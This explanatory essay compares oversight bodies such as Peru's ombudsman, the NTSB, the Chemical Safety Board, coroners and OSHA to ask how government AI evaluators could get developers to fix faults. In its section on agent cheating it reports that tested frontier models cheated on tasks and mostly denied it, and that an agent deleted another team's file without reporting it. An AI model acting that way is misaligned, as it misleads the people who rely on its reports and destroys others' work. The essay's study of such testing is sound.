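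However, Jensen warns that a large caseload can overwhelm a commission, or take up so much of its attention that it never addresses wider faults. The alternative is a national inquiry, in which the commission picks one subject and takes evidence from across the country. One Australian inquiry led to amendments to 85 federal laws. Malaysia's commission published an inquiry into indigenous land rights in April 2013, and the cabinet formed a committee on the subject in June 2015. An inquiry can expose a systemic fault faster than a gradual build-up of complaints can, but it directly helps fewer people, so it is less likely to win a commission the kind of support that Peru's ombudsman had.

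Government AI evaluators lack such public support because ordinary chatbot users have no dealings with them. They might gain it by taking complaints about AI products. Evaluators would learn little this way about rare and severe dangers, such as help with building a weapon, because people are unlikely to complain about those before the harm is done.

### Independence on paper and in practice

Peru's ombudsman still rests on the 1993 constitution and a 1995 law, but campaigners now doubt the office's independence. In September 2025 a coalition of 74 civil society groups complained to GANHRI. The groups alleged a lack of transparency in how a commission chaired by the ombudsman chose new members of the National Board of Justice in 2024. They also criticised the office's position on an amnesty law and said the office was restricting access to the archives of the country's Truth and Reconciliation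 Commission.

GANHRI's secretariat sent the office the complaint on 5 September and a reminder ten days later. The office did not acknowledge either email. According to GANHRI, the subcommittee opened a special review in October, citing concerns about the office's perceived independence and its willingness to tackle systemic violations.

The office did respond once its grade was at stake. It told the subcommittee that it had challenged the amnesty law as unconstitutional, that the archives were open except for cases under investigation, and that some of the groups might have acted in bad faith. In April 2026 the subcommittee recommended that the office keep its A grade. GANHRI considered the matter closed "at this time" and reminded the office to make timely public statements during national emergencies. The next full review is due in 2027.

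The special review therefore got answers from an office that had ignored two emails, but it's less clear that the review changed anything else. The subcommittee recorded the office's replies without saying which of the disputed facts it believed.

A government can also weaken a commission without changing its founding law, by leaving the top job empty or cutting its funding. Peru has twice gone about five years without appointing a permanent ombudsman, according to an earlier review by GANHRI. Funding cuts are not limited to authoritarian states. *The Guardian* reported in 2012 that Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission had lost half its workforce.

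*Explaining institutional strength* (Lacatus, 2019) found a similar gap between rules and results in Hungary and Poland. Both countries' ombudsmen were among the strongest in Europe on paper, and they kept most of that formal strength while their governments pushed through legal reforms that violated human rights.

Lacatus and Carraro (2023) argue in *National human rights institutions* that commissions need independence in practice as well as in law. The British and American AI evaluators are parts of government, so they lack even legal independence. But Lacatus and Carraro also say that commissions need the government's cooperation to work effectively. A commission therefore has to be willing to anger officials whose files and goodwill it will soon need again. The Scottish health boards' complaints about their ombudsman suggest that this is hard even when the subject is hospital care.

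A commission can resolve this tension by giving in to its government. *National Human Rights Institutions in Africa* (Sundström, 2022) describes some commissions that serve as watchdogs and others that serve as lapdogs to their governments. A commission that defers to its government could still have a high acceptance rate.

### Does strong design cause effectiveness?

Governments that intend to respect human rights may pass strong laws for their commissions and then listen to the commissions. If so, strong design and effectiveness would be correlated even if the design had no effect of its own. Other governments set up a commission for show. Linos and Pegram suspect that some commissions are "designed to fail", with rules chosen by the people who have the most to lose from an effective commission.

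Willingness probably isn't the whole explanation. Linos and Pegram (2016) found that both democracies and authoritarian states closely followed the Paris Principles where the wording was firm. Many authoritarian governments therefore have commissions with safeguards they probably would not have chosen on their own.

Lacatus also found that outside pressure mattered. She scored the commissions of 50 European and neighbouring states on 11 design features from 1994 to 2017. The strongest predictor of improvement was having to meet conditions for joining the European Union. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a government that wants to join the Union may also be more willing to respect rights.

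Where the Principles were flexible, authoritarian states ignored the optional tasks or did less about them. This is a problem for the finding about complaints, because handling them is optional. The governments that allow it are likely to be the more willing ones, and their commissions might have done well without it. Peru is a counterexample, because its ombudsman could take complaints from the start and built its reputation under a hostile president. But it is only one country, and Linos and Pegram may have picked it because it did well.

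Some governments have also regretted creating commissions. Linos and Pegram report that hostile coalitions later dismantled or undermined many commissions because the commissions had become too effective. That would be hard to explain if commissions worked only where governments wanted them to. It suggests that design can give a commission influence but can't guarantee that it will last.

A better test would follow commissions whose rules changed while the same government stayed in power. Lacatus's data would be a good starting point because they track rule changes over more than two decades, but her study did not examine the effect on human rights.

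## What does a duty to reply add to a recommendation?

Peru's ombudsman left two emails about a complaint unanswered and responded only when its grade was at risk. A duty to reply makes that kind of silence unlawful. It requires the recipient of a recommendation to answer by a deadline, though the recipient can still refuse to follow the recommendation.

Safety investigators' recommendations are a useful test of a duty to reply. Many go to private companies, and in the United States only some recipients are legally required to reply.

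### How American crash investigators follow up

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with significant accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. By September 2025 it had made 15,682 recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients, including regulators, state governments, manufacturers, airlines and trade associations (NTSB, *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, 2026).

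A seaplane crash in September 2022 illustrates the process. The mechanism that controlled the plane's pitch lacked a lock ring, so part of it unscrewed in flight. The pilot and all nine passengers died. The NTSB sent recommendations to the American and Canadian aviation regulators and to the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada.

The NTSB initially records every recommendation as "Open—Await Response". Its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* page asks recipients to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, and to explain what they have done or will do and by when. They can propose a different solution to the same problem. Staff assess the reply and draft a grade, which the board members must approve. While a recommendation stays open, the recipient should send an update at least once a year.

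The main grades combine "open" or "closed" with "acceptable" or "unacceptable". According to the NTSB's *Status Explanation*, an open recommendation gets an "unacceptable" if the recipient disputes the need for it, argues unsuccessfully for an alternative, or acts too slowly. "Closed—acceptable" comes close to confirming implementation, because the NTSB has reviewed what the recipient did. "Closed—unacceptable" usually means the NTSB has given up.

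De Havilland Canada made the lock ring a single-use part, warned operators about unapproved seals and rewrote its assembly instructions. In April 2026 the NTSB closed three recommendations as a result, according to its *Safety Recommendations* page.

Much of this work is correspondence. In 2025 the NTSB's recommendations staff assessed 132 replies, held 62 meetings with recipients and followed up 138 times by email or phone, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, found an average of about seven letters per recommendation, and as many as 22.

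### Who has to reply

The legal duty to reply is narrower than the NTSB's procedure. Section 1135 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the transport secretary to answer each recommendation formally and in writing within 90 days. The secretary must state whether they intend to adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, with a timetable for anything they will adopt and detailed reasons for anything they refuse. The NTSB must publish both the recommendation and the answer in a free public database.

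The secretary also has to report to Congress every year on which recommendations about airline operations the department has refused and which it has promised to adopt but not finished. The secretary must explain any missed deadlines.

In practice the duty covers the agencies inside the transport department, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to the FAA website, any recipient has to respond formally, but section 1135 names only the secretary. The NTSB's instructions to companies begin with the request "Please respond."

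### Do recipients with the duty do better?

The NTSB's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* says that 82% of the agency's recommendations since 1967 have reached an "acceptable" status. Another 1,143 were open at the end of September 2025.

The 82% is probably not a pure implementation rate. The report describes these recommendations as closed, but in the late 2000s the NTSB's acceptance rate also counted open ones if it approved of the recipient's plans. The rate excluded recommendations still awaiting a reply, so a recipient who stayed silent didn't lower it. If the method is the same today, the 82% includes some recommendations that have been planned but not carried out, and leaves out some that haven't been answered.

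The acceptance rate also changed little between 1988, when it was 80.5%, and 2008, when it was 82.2%, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009). If the rate covers every recommendation since 1967, even a very bad year would barely change it, because the 131 recommendations issued in 2025 are less than 1% of the total.

Roggow gives a clearer picture by following the 187 aviation recommendations that the NTSB made from 2015 to 2019. By January 2025, the NTSB had closed 80 of them (43%) as acceptable and 29 as unacceptable. Another 69 were still open, and the remaining nine had closed for other reasons, such as the recipient no longer existing. The older formula would give an acceptance rate of about 76% for the same recommendations. The closed recommendations took an average of 1,381 days, or nearly four years, to close, and that average will rise as the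 older open ones close.

The annual report allows a rough comparison of recipients with and without the duty. In 2025 the NTSB closed 33 recommendations to the transport department's agencies, 27 of them (82%) as acceptable. It closed 92 to everyone else, 86 (93%) as acceptable. The NTSB website gives lower totals for the same year, so the exact percentages depend on how the NTSB counts. In the late 2000s the two groups were closer, with acceptance rates of just under 82% for the department and just over 82% for all recipients together.

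Recipients with a duty to reply do no better, and recently they seem to have done somewhat worse. But the two groups get different requests, so this doesn't mean the duty is useless. De Havilland Canada could satisfy the NTSB by changing its own manual. The FAA often has to write a rule for a whole industry, and Randy Babbitt, a former FAA head, points out that such a rule needs a cost-benefit analysis and has to go through the White House budget office.

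The comparison also leaves out companies that never answer, since their recommendations may stay open. Roggow found trade associations that had never replied, and some companies may not have replied either. Private companies accounted for only 10 of the 79 recommendations that the NTSB closed as acceptable in the 2025 fiscal year, so "everyone else" mostly means recipients other than companies. A fairer test would compare similar requests, such as a change to a training manual, across recipients with and without a duty to reply.

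### Replies that change nothing

A recipient can meet the deadline for replying without engaging with the recommendation. In 2021 the NTSB asked the FAA to tell its inspectors about an accident and to emphasise the existing guidance on airlines going through upheaval, such as a merger or bankruptcy. The FAA replied that it had covered the accident in its daily staff broadcast and considered the matter complete. But the broadcast predated the recommendation and didn't emphasise the guidance. The NTSB closed the recommendation in 2025 and classed the FAA's response as unacceptable.

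Two other recommendations closed that year. In one, the NTSB sought guidance for inspectors who oversee certain lightly regulated commercial flights, and in the other, a single set of national standards for air tours. The FAA's replies, as the NTSB summarises them, were almost identical in wording.

The railway regulator's record looks worse. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism centre's finding that the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had acted on five of 81 NTSB recommendations. The FRA is also part of the transport department, so it has the same duty to reply.

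An empty reply is useful mainly to people outside the exchange. Because the letters are public, Featherston, Sterman and colleagues could search them for *Up in the Air*. They looked at aviation recommendations where the NTSB had graded the FAA's response unacceptable, and found the word "cost" in the correspondence on 90 of these recommendations. They also found that nearly a quarter of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA over 25 years had ended with a grade of unacceptable or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash.

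One of the recommendations they tracked dates from 2016 and asks the FAA to require flight data recorders on charter and other on-demand flights. The NTSB has repeated it five times in response to later accidents, which killed at least 19 people, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant and eight others in a 2020 helicopter crash. The FAA did eventually carry out another recommendation from the same investigation. In 2024, after the NTSB had repeated the request several times, it required these operators to adopt formal systems for managing safety.

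The collision of an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, shows how differently the same department can treat two recommendations. In March 2025 the NTSB made urgent recommendations about the airspace around the airport, and it says the transport secretary acted on them immediately. But it had also urged the FAA for two decades to require equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them. The FAA still hadn't done so when the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that the equipment would have prevented the accident, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*.

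The duty to reply was the same in both cases, so the difference probably has more to do with public attention after the crash and the cost of equipping whole fleets.

The NTSB finished its investigation in January 2026 with 50 recommendations. Six months later it complained that the country was "no closer" to addressing many of the serious safety gaps. AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* reports that the agency was also pressing Congress to agree on a final version of two competing bills. A long public record of warnings and refusals gives legislators something to act on, but in this case they paid attention only after 67 people had died.

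### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) uses a similar system for accidents at chemical plants and refineries. Federal law requires the Environmental Protection Agency and the labor secretary to answer its recommendations within 180 days, but does not require companies to answer. The CSB's *Recent Recommendation Status Updates* page names each recipient, including companies, and gives the current grade of each recommendation.

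In March 2026, 119 of the CSB's 1,035 recommendations were open, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2026). A later count on the CSB website showed 127 of 1,054 open, so 88% were closed. The 88% isn't comparable with the NTSB's 82%, because a recommendation can also close after a refusal.

The time it takes to close a recommendation varies widely. In May 2026 the CSB recommended that a molasses company add information to its safety data sheets about the temperature at which a sugar product decomposes. The company has already done so to the CSB's satisfaction. In March 2026 the CSB closed a recommendation to California's governor and legislature, more than 13 years after the Richmond refinery fire that prompted it. A company can edit a data sheet without the agreement that a legislature needs to pass a law.

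The CSB's future has been insecure. The White House proposed closing it in the fiscal 2026 budget, though a Senate committee backed funding of $14.4 million, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board again without a quorum but pledges more ‘terrific work’*. The five-member board has had only two confirmed members since July 2025, and a government inspector general listed the vacancies among the CSB's top management challenges, according to AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026).

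The CSB was still operating in August 2026, when it published a recommendation that Nippon Steel North America set up a company-wide safety programme. If it had closed, it could no longer have checked and graded the replies to more than 100 open recommendations.

### Coroners' reports in England and Wales

The duty to reply to coroners in England and Wales is wider than the duty to reply to either American board, but the follow-up is weaker. A coroner investigates deaths that are violent, unnatural or unexplained. If an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must send a "prevention of future deaths" report to whoever could reduce that risk, such as a hospital, a minister or a private company.

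All these recipients have 56 days to reply. They must say what they have done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why they propose to do nothing.

However, there is no fine for ignoring the deadline, and coroners cannot make anyone act. They also don't grade the replies. In their reports, coroners describe a concern and say that the recipient should act, but they normally let the recipient choose the remedy. This means a coroner doesn't have to redesign a hospital's procedures, but there is often no specific recommendation to check the reply against.

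France and colleagues (2023), in *Preventable deaths involving medicines*, examined 704 of these reports. Of the 1,245 replies they expected to find on the judiciary's website, 630 (51%) were missing. Some recipients may have sent replies that never reached the website, so the share who ignored the coroner could be much lower. This uncertainty is a weakness of the system, because families and researchers can't tell whether a recipient refused to answer or the records are incomplete.

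One of the researchers, Georgia Richards, built a public website, the Preventable Deaths Tracker, to collect the reports and replies in a form people can analyse. Since 2025 the Chief Coroner, the judge who leads the coroner system, has also published a list of recipients who failed to reply. It is unclear how much difference the list has made. It could embarrass a hospital or company into replying, but it puts no pressure on one that sends an empty reply on time.

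### What makes a reply useful

A duty to reply by a deadline makes it obvious when a recipient hasn't answered a recommendation. It also makes somebody in the organisation responsible for an answer, and gives legislators, journalists and bereaved families a reason to ask about it. If the recipient rejects the recommendation, its reasons are on record before the next accident, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that nobody knew about the risk.

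The English system has a deadline and a wider legal duty to reply, yet the NTSB seems to get more from companies that have no such duty. One likely reason is that its staff chase late replies and question weak ones. Another is that it publishes a judgement of each reply. Without that judgement, a reader would have to know the subject well to notice, for example, that a broadcast to inspectors left out the guidance it was supposed to emphasise.

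The NTSB also keeps recommendations, replies and grades in one database, so anyone can see whether a recipient has refused the same request before. Keeping such a database costs little compared with investigating crashes, and a similar one would help coroners even if the law stayed the same.

Companies in transport also have a regulator watching them. De Havilland Canada knew that two aviation authorities had received recommendations about the same crash, and either might have forced changes if the company had done nothing. There is no way to tell how much this influenced the company, which also had a strong interest in preventing another crash. But the FAA's record shows that having a regulator with the power to force changes helps little if the regulator won't use that power.

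These systems differ in too many ways to measure what each feature contributes. Crediting the duty to reply alone would overstate the evidence. Staff and public grades probably do the most to get a meaningful answer, while whether anything changes seems to depend more on cost and on whether a regulator or legislature is willing to act.

A government AI evaluator could copy some of the NTSB's methods without a new law. It could number its recommendations, ask for a reply by a set date and publish a grade, if its access agreements with developers allowed this. It might have to withhold the details of a fault until the developer had fixed it, but it could still announce that a reply was overdue.

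Ninety days would often be too long, because a developer can release a new model in that time. The British evaluator also has no regulator backing it that could require the change if a developer gave an empty answer.

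## When does publishing a finding change what a company does?

An evaluator without a regulator's backing can still publish its findings. Publication alone does a company little harm, but it matters if someone who learns of the finding cares about it and can do something the company wants to avoid.

### Whose reaction could hurt a company?

For a published finding to change what a company does, the company's customers have to be able to buy elsewhere. Starbucks stopped doing business with a flavouring manufacturer a week after a US safety agency publicised violations there, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. For AI developers, the closest equivalent is a business customer that can move its work to another developer's model. Someone who uses a chatbot for free can leave just as easily, but the developer loses little revenue.

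To act on a published finding, staff need to be able to get a job elsewhere or have enough bargaining power to demand changes. Skilled AI researchers usually have both. But unlike factory hazards, which threaten the workers themselves, a model that helps someone make a weapon mainly endangers outsiders, so an AI developer's staff would have to act on principle.

Investors can sell their shares or pressure managers, but they have little reason to unless they expect the fault to cost money, for instance through lost sales or lawsuits. Legislators can change the law, though the American air safety record suggests they may not act on a published warning until people have died. Journalists matter mostly because they tell everyone else about a finding, so they have to be able to explain it.

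Rival firms can advertise their own better results. They may also fix the same fault because they worry about being named next. This second effect has the best evidence.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines those that break safety rules. In 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever a fine exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. The releases named the employer and described the violations, and OSHA sent them to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA did not disclose the cutoff, so employers could hardly aim for a fine just below it.

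Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this rule as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, except that it is more likely to appear in the local paper. For workplaces just above and just below the cutoff, he compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces nearby in the same industry.

Johnson (2017), an earlier draft of the paper, gives the calculation for neighbouring workplaces within 5 kilometres. Inspectors found an average of 2.36 violations per inspection near workplaces just below the cutoff for a press release, and 0.45 fewer near those just above it. But OSHA's offices applied the rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of an actual release, which is about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, or a 73% reduction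 from 2.36.

The reduction was about 36% within 10 kilometres and 30% within 50, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020). The draft found no effect on other industries at any distance. It also found fewer serious accidents at neighbouring workplaces, which suggests that employers were making workplaces safer as well as preparing for inspections.

Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to match the improvement from one press release. The number is so large partly because an inspection mainly affects the workplace inspected, while a release can influence every similar employer in the area. The estimate also depends on which employers he counts. The draft's figure was "at least 40", leaving out any effect on workplaces that OSHA never inspected or that were more than 5 kilometres away.

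It's harder to say what effect a press release would have if the agency couldn't fine anyone. The workplaces on either side of the cutoff had paid almost the same fines, so the fines themselves don't explain the difference between their neighbours. But a release might have reminded the neighbours that OSHA could fine them too.

Johnson tested one version of this explanation, that managers used the releases to learn what inspectors were looking for. If so, they should mostly have fixed the kinds of violation that the releases described, but other violations fell at least as much. This doesn't rule out a more general fear of inspection, which would lead managers to fix everything.

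The better evidence against that explanation is that press releases led employers to improve only where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Johnson concludes that employers feared their workers' response, such as demands for safer conditions or higher pay. But even here, that fear is hard to separate from the fear of inspections, because a worker's complaint can trigger one.

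A former head of OSHA has said that company lawyers told him their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about the fine. That may be partly because the fines were small, with the average inspection ending in penalties of about $4,600.

### Crash ratings without fines

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has no power to fine anyone. It crashes new cars and publishes ratings of how well they protect the people inside. In 2012 it added a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Many models did badly, and manufacturers later strengthened dozens of them. Car buyers can easily act on a rating like this, and manufacturers can advertise a good one.

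In 2016 the institute ran the same crash test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one performed as well on the passenger side. Some manufacturers had reinforced only the side that the institute rated. The institute began rating the passenger side the next year.

There was no comparison group of unrated manufacturers, so in principle lawsuits or federal safety standards could have prompted the redesigns. But the lopsided cars are good evidence that the ratings were responsible. A passenger needs protection as much as a driver does, and it's hard to see why else a manufacturer would strengthen only one side.

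### The face-analysis audits

The best-known test of whether publicity changes what AI companies do predates today's general-purpose models. In early 2018, an audit called Gender Shades publicly named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii for selling software that often misidentified people's sex from photographs, especially for women with darker skin. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini reported retesting the three companies' software in August 2018, along with software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

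All three companies named in the audit released new versions of their systems within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group.

The effect of being named is the improvement at the named companies minus any improvement that would have happened anyway. Amazon and Kairos could help to estimate the second number only if someone had also tested them at the time of the first audit. There are no earlier figures for either company, so the gap between the two groups can't be treated as the effect of being named.

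The results don't show how much of the named companies' improvement of 17.7 to 30.4 points came from publicity, because they don't include Amazon's error rate at the time of the first audit. If that rate was the same as in the later audit, Amazon made no progress without being named, and publicity could explain the whole improvement. If it was 10 points higher, Amazon improved by 10 points without being named, which leaves 7.7 to 20.4 points that publicity could explain.

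The study shows that the named companies could greatly reduce the problem within months, and that two competitors still had high error rates after they had done so. It can't rule out that the named companies would have released better versions anyway. With only five companies in the study, one firm's release schedule could also change the results. And since the researchers used the same set of photographs both times, a company may have tuned its software to that set.

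The results for Amazon and Kairos are also surprising given the OSHA result, in which employers improved without being named. Both companies could have read the first audit and realised that they might be next. Seven months should have been long enough to respond, because Johnson saw neighbouring employers respond within the first six months. A likelier reason for the difference is that factory workers can act on a newspaper story about their own industry, whereas the people whom face-analysis software gets wrong rarely buy it.

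### Grading AI developers

Public comparisons of AI developers now cover much more than one kind of error. Since November 2024, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded companies on how they manage the dangers of AI. The forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying of the first set of grades, "The purpose of this is not to shame anybody."

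The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
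| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one rose, four fell and three stayed the same. If bad grades reliably made companies improve, one would expect more of them to have risen. But some of the changes are tiny, and OpenAI missed another C+ by 0.02 points. The institute also added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, which may explain part of the decline.

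Meta is the company most likely to have responded to the Future of Life Institute's safety grades. It got an F in 2024, a D in December 2025 and then a D+. The institute credits Meta with paying outsiders who report faults that could lead to catastrophe, and with a more detailed safety framework, the document in which a developer explains how it will handle severe risks. However, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks, and all five companies did so as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the law may have influenced them more than the grades did.

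Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, however, all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some said that whether they paused would depend on what their competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable. If a company cares most about what its rivals do, a grade that doesn't drive away customers or staff is unlikely to change its mind.

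No developer appears to have said publicly that it changed a model or a policy because of its grade in the index. This is weak evidence that the index had no effect, since companies seldom credit their critics. The institute could make any influence easier to see by tracking its recommendations, as American crash investigators do. The July edition lists recommendations for each company. Anthropic's include restoring its pause commitment and replacing qualitative danger thresholds with numerical ones, and the institute could record in a later edition whether Anthropic had done either.

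### Counting how often AI agents cheat

A finding about a specific fault is easier to follow up than an overall grade. In July 2026, UK AISI reported on its tests of five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

On 1 December the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer, cheat on ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

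The test has 25 scenarios, and cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs. Gray Swan dates its report on Neon to 18 November, almost two weeks before the tracker's launch, so bad publicity from the tracker doesn't explain the low rate. UK AISI's July finding came early enough to have had some influence, but there is no sign that it did, and the two tests are too different for a before-and-after comparison. Google also had its own reasons to fix the problem, because few customers want an agent that fakes its work.

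Developers have not yet made any changes because of the tracker. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes it will start a "race to the top" on safety, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. A good test of the tracker's influence would be whether the worst-ranked developers improve faster on the published benchmarks than on similar, unpublished faults. UK AISI could run a simpler test by repeating its July test on the same developers' next models.

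### Better scores without better safety

Companies can improve a published score without fixing the underlying problem, as the lopsided SUVs showed. This is even easier with AI models. If the test questions are public, they can end up in the training data for a developer's next model, which may then do well on those questions without improving on others.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private for this reason. But outsiders then can't check whether the questions are fair, so they have to trust the tester. A government evaluator could partly solve this problem by letting another country's evaluator inspect its questions, or by publishing questions once it has replaced them.

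The safety index has a different weakness, which is that much of its evidence comes from documents companies publish and their answers to a survey. Answering the survey counts towards the grade, and the five companies that answered it are the top five in the table. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions, but a company could also raise its grade somewhat through better paperwork alone.

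Tuning to a test can do some good. A car with a stronger driver's side is safer than one with two weak sides, and a model that has stopped cheating in 25 varied scenarios has probably stopped in some others. To get companies to fix more than what was first tested, an evaluator has to keep widening the test after it publishes, as the insurers' institute did when it started rating the passenger side.

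### Can readers judge the results?

Few people can judge a benchmark's quality, and a single grade may mislead the rest. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the index's scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use, because they also cover matters such as governance and transparency.

Rankings also change with the test, so a customer who wanted "the safest model" would choose differently depending on which test they used. Google had the worst result in the cheating test, but two of its Gemini 4 models did best in Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for a model from Nvidia.

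Crash-test ratings changed cars even though most buyers couldn't design a crash test. For a finding about an AI model, it may likewise be enough that some readers understand the result and others can act on a simple version of it. Kolter gives the example of a company that wants to run an openly available model for its own employees and needs to know that the model behaves reasonably by default. Such a company may well have technical staff who can understand the details behind the headline number.

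How an evaluator presents a finding therefore matters. If all five models cheated, a customer has no reason to switch unless the evaluator also says how often each one did. A ranking shows customers which models did better and gives the winner something to advertise. It also makes the evaluator's mistakes more harmful, since a company with a wrongly low score could lose business.

### The risk of losing access

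Public criticism could make a developer less willing to give the critic access. OSHA doesn't have this problem because it has the legal power to inspect workplaces, and the insurers' institute can buy its cars from dealers. An evaluator that tests AI models after their release is in a similar position to the car testers, as long as the developer sells access to the public.

Pre-release testing depends much more on goodwill. Access agreements can also limit what a tester may publish. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluators will produce meaningful oversight. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its conclusions, even if nobody asks it to. Evaluators may also stay silent for other reasons, so CAISSI's halt to publication doesn't by itself show that a developer objected.

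A government tester can reduce the risk by reporting faults privately before release and publishing comparisons only of models that are already on sale. A developer might still resent a bad result and refuse access next time. But if companies such as Gray Swan will publish similar results anyway, refusing access does less to prevent embarrassment, and the developer loses the chance to hear about a fault while it can still fix it quietly.

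## What do AI developers change after government testers find a fault?

Much of what a government AI evaluator can offer a developer in return for access is the chance to fix faults quietly before release. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have fixed faults that government testers reported to them, in some cases with substantial changes. Nearly all the detail comes from the two companies, which had a strong incentive to present themselves as responsive.

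### How a test runs

The developer decides what to give outside testers and when. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Government evaluators have sometimes started much earlier. UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). That was two months before the company released ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and three months before it released GPT-5.

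Testers can learn little about how much a model knows about pathogens if it refuses to discuss them. Developers therefore often give testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

OpenAI helped UK AISI test the company's safeguards by providing prototypes, its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar help for British and American testers, who received a record of known vulnerabilities and live scores from the company's classifiers, the programs that flag harmful content.

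This makes testing faster but less like a real attack. OpenAI acknowledges that malicious users would have had much more trouble finding some of the failures UK AISI found. Testers may therefore report weaknesses that few attackers would have reached, though attackers also have longer to look.

The testers report faults directly to the developer's technical staff, who make changes, and then the testers try again. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week in the summer of 2025, while Anthropic kept channels open for daily communication at critical times. In the United States, staff from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

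The public usually sees much less, often a few sentences in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. The company whose model was tested therefore writes much of the public record.

### What the agreements say

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with what was then the US AI Safety Institute, promising it access to models before and after release. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) pointed out that the full text was not public. The announcement didn't specify which findings would call for action or mention any consequence for ignoring them, and neither company had to disclose safety problems publicly.

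In May 2026 the same centre, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release and allow testing in classified settings. The centre has renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased. NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but gives no example of one.

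British access also began with a voluntary pledge, in 2023. By June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had let UK AISI test models before release, but Haven found it uncertain whether OpenAI had. A year later OpenAI was sharing its internal rules and unfinished safeguards with the institute, so the early record was a poor guide to what the company later shared. UK AISI has since signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which the institute describes as expanding their existing work.

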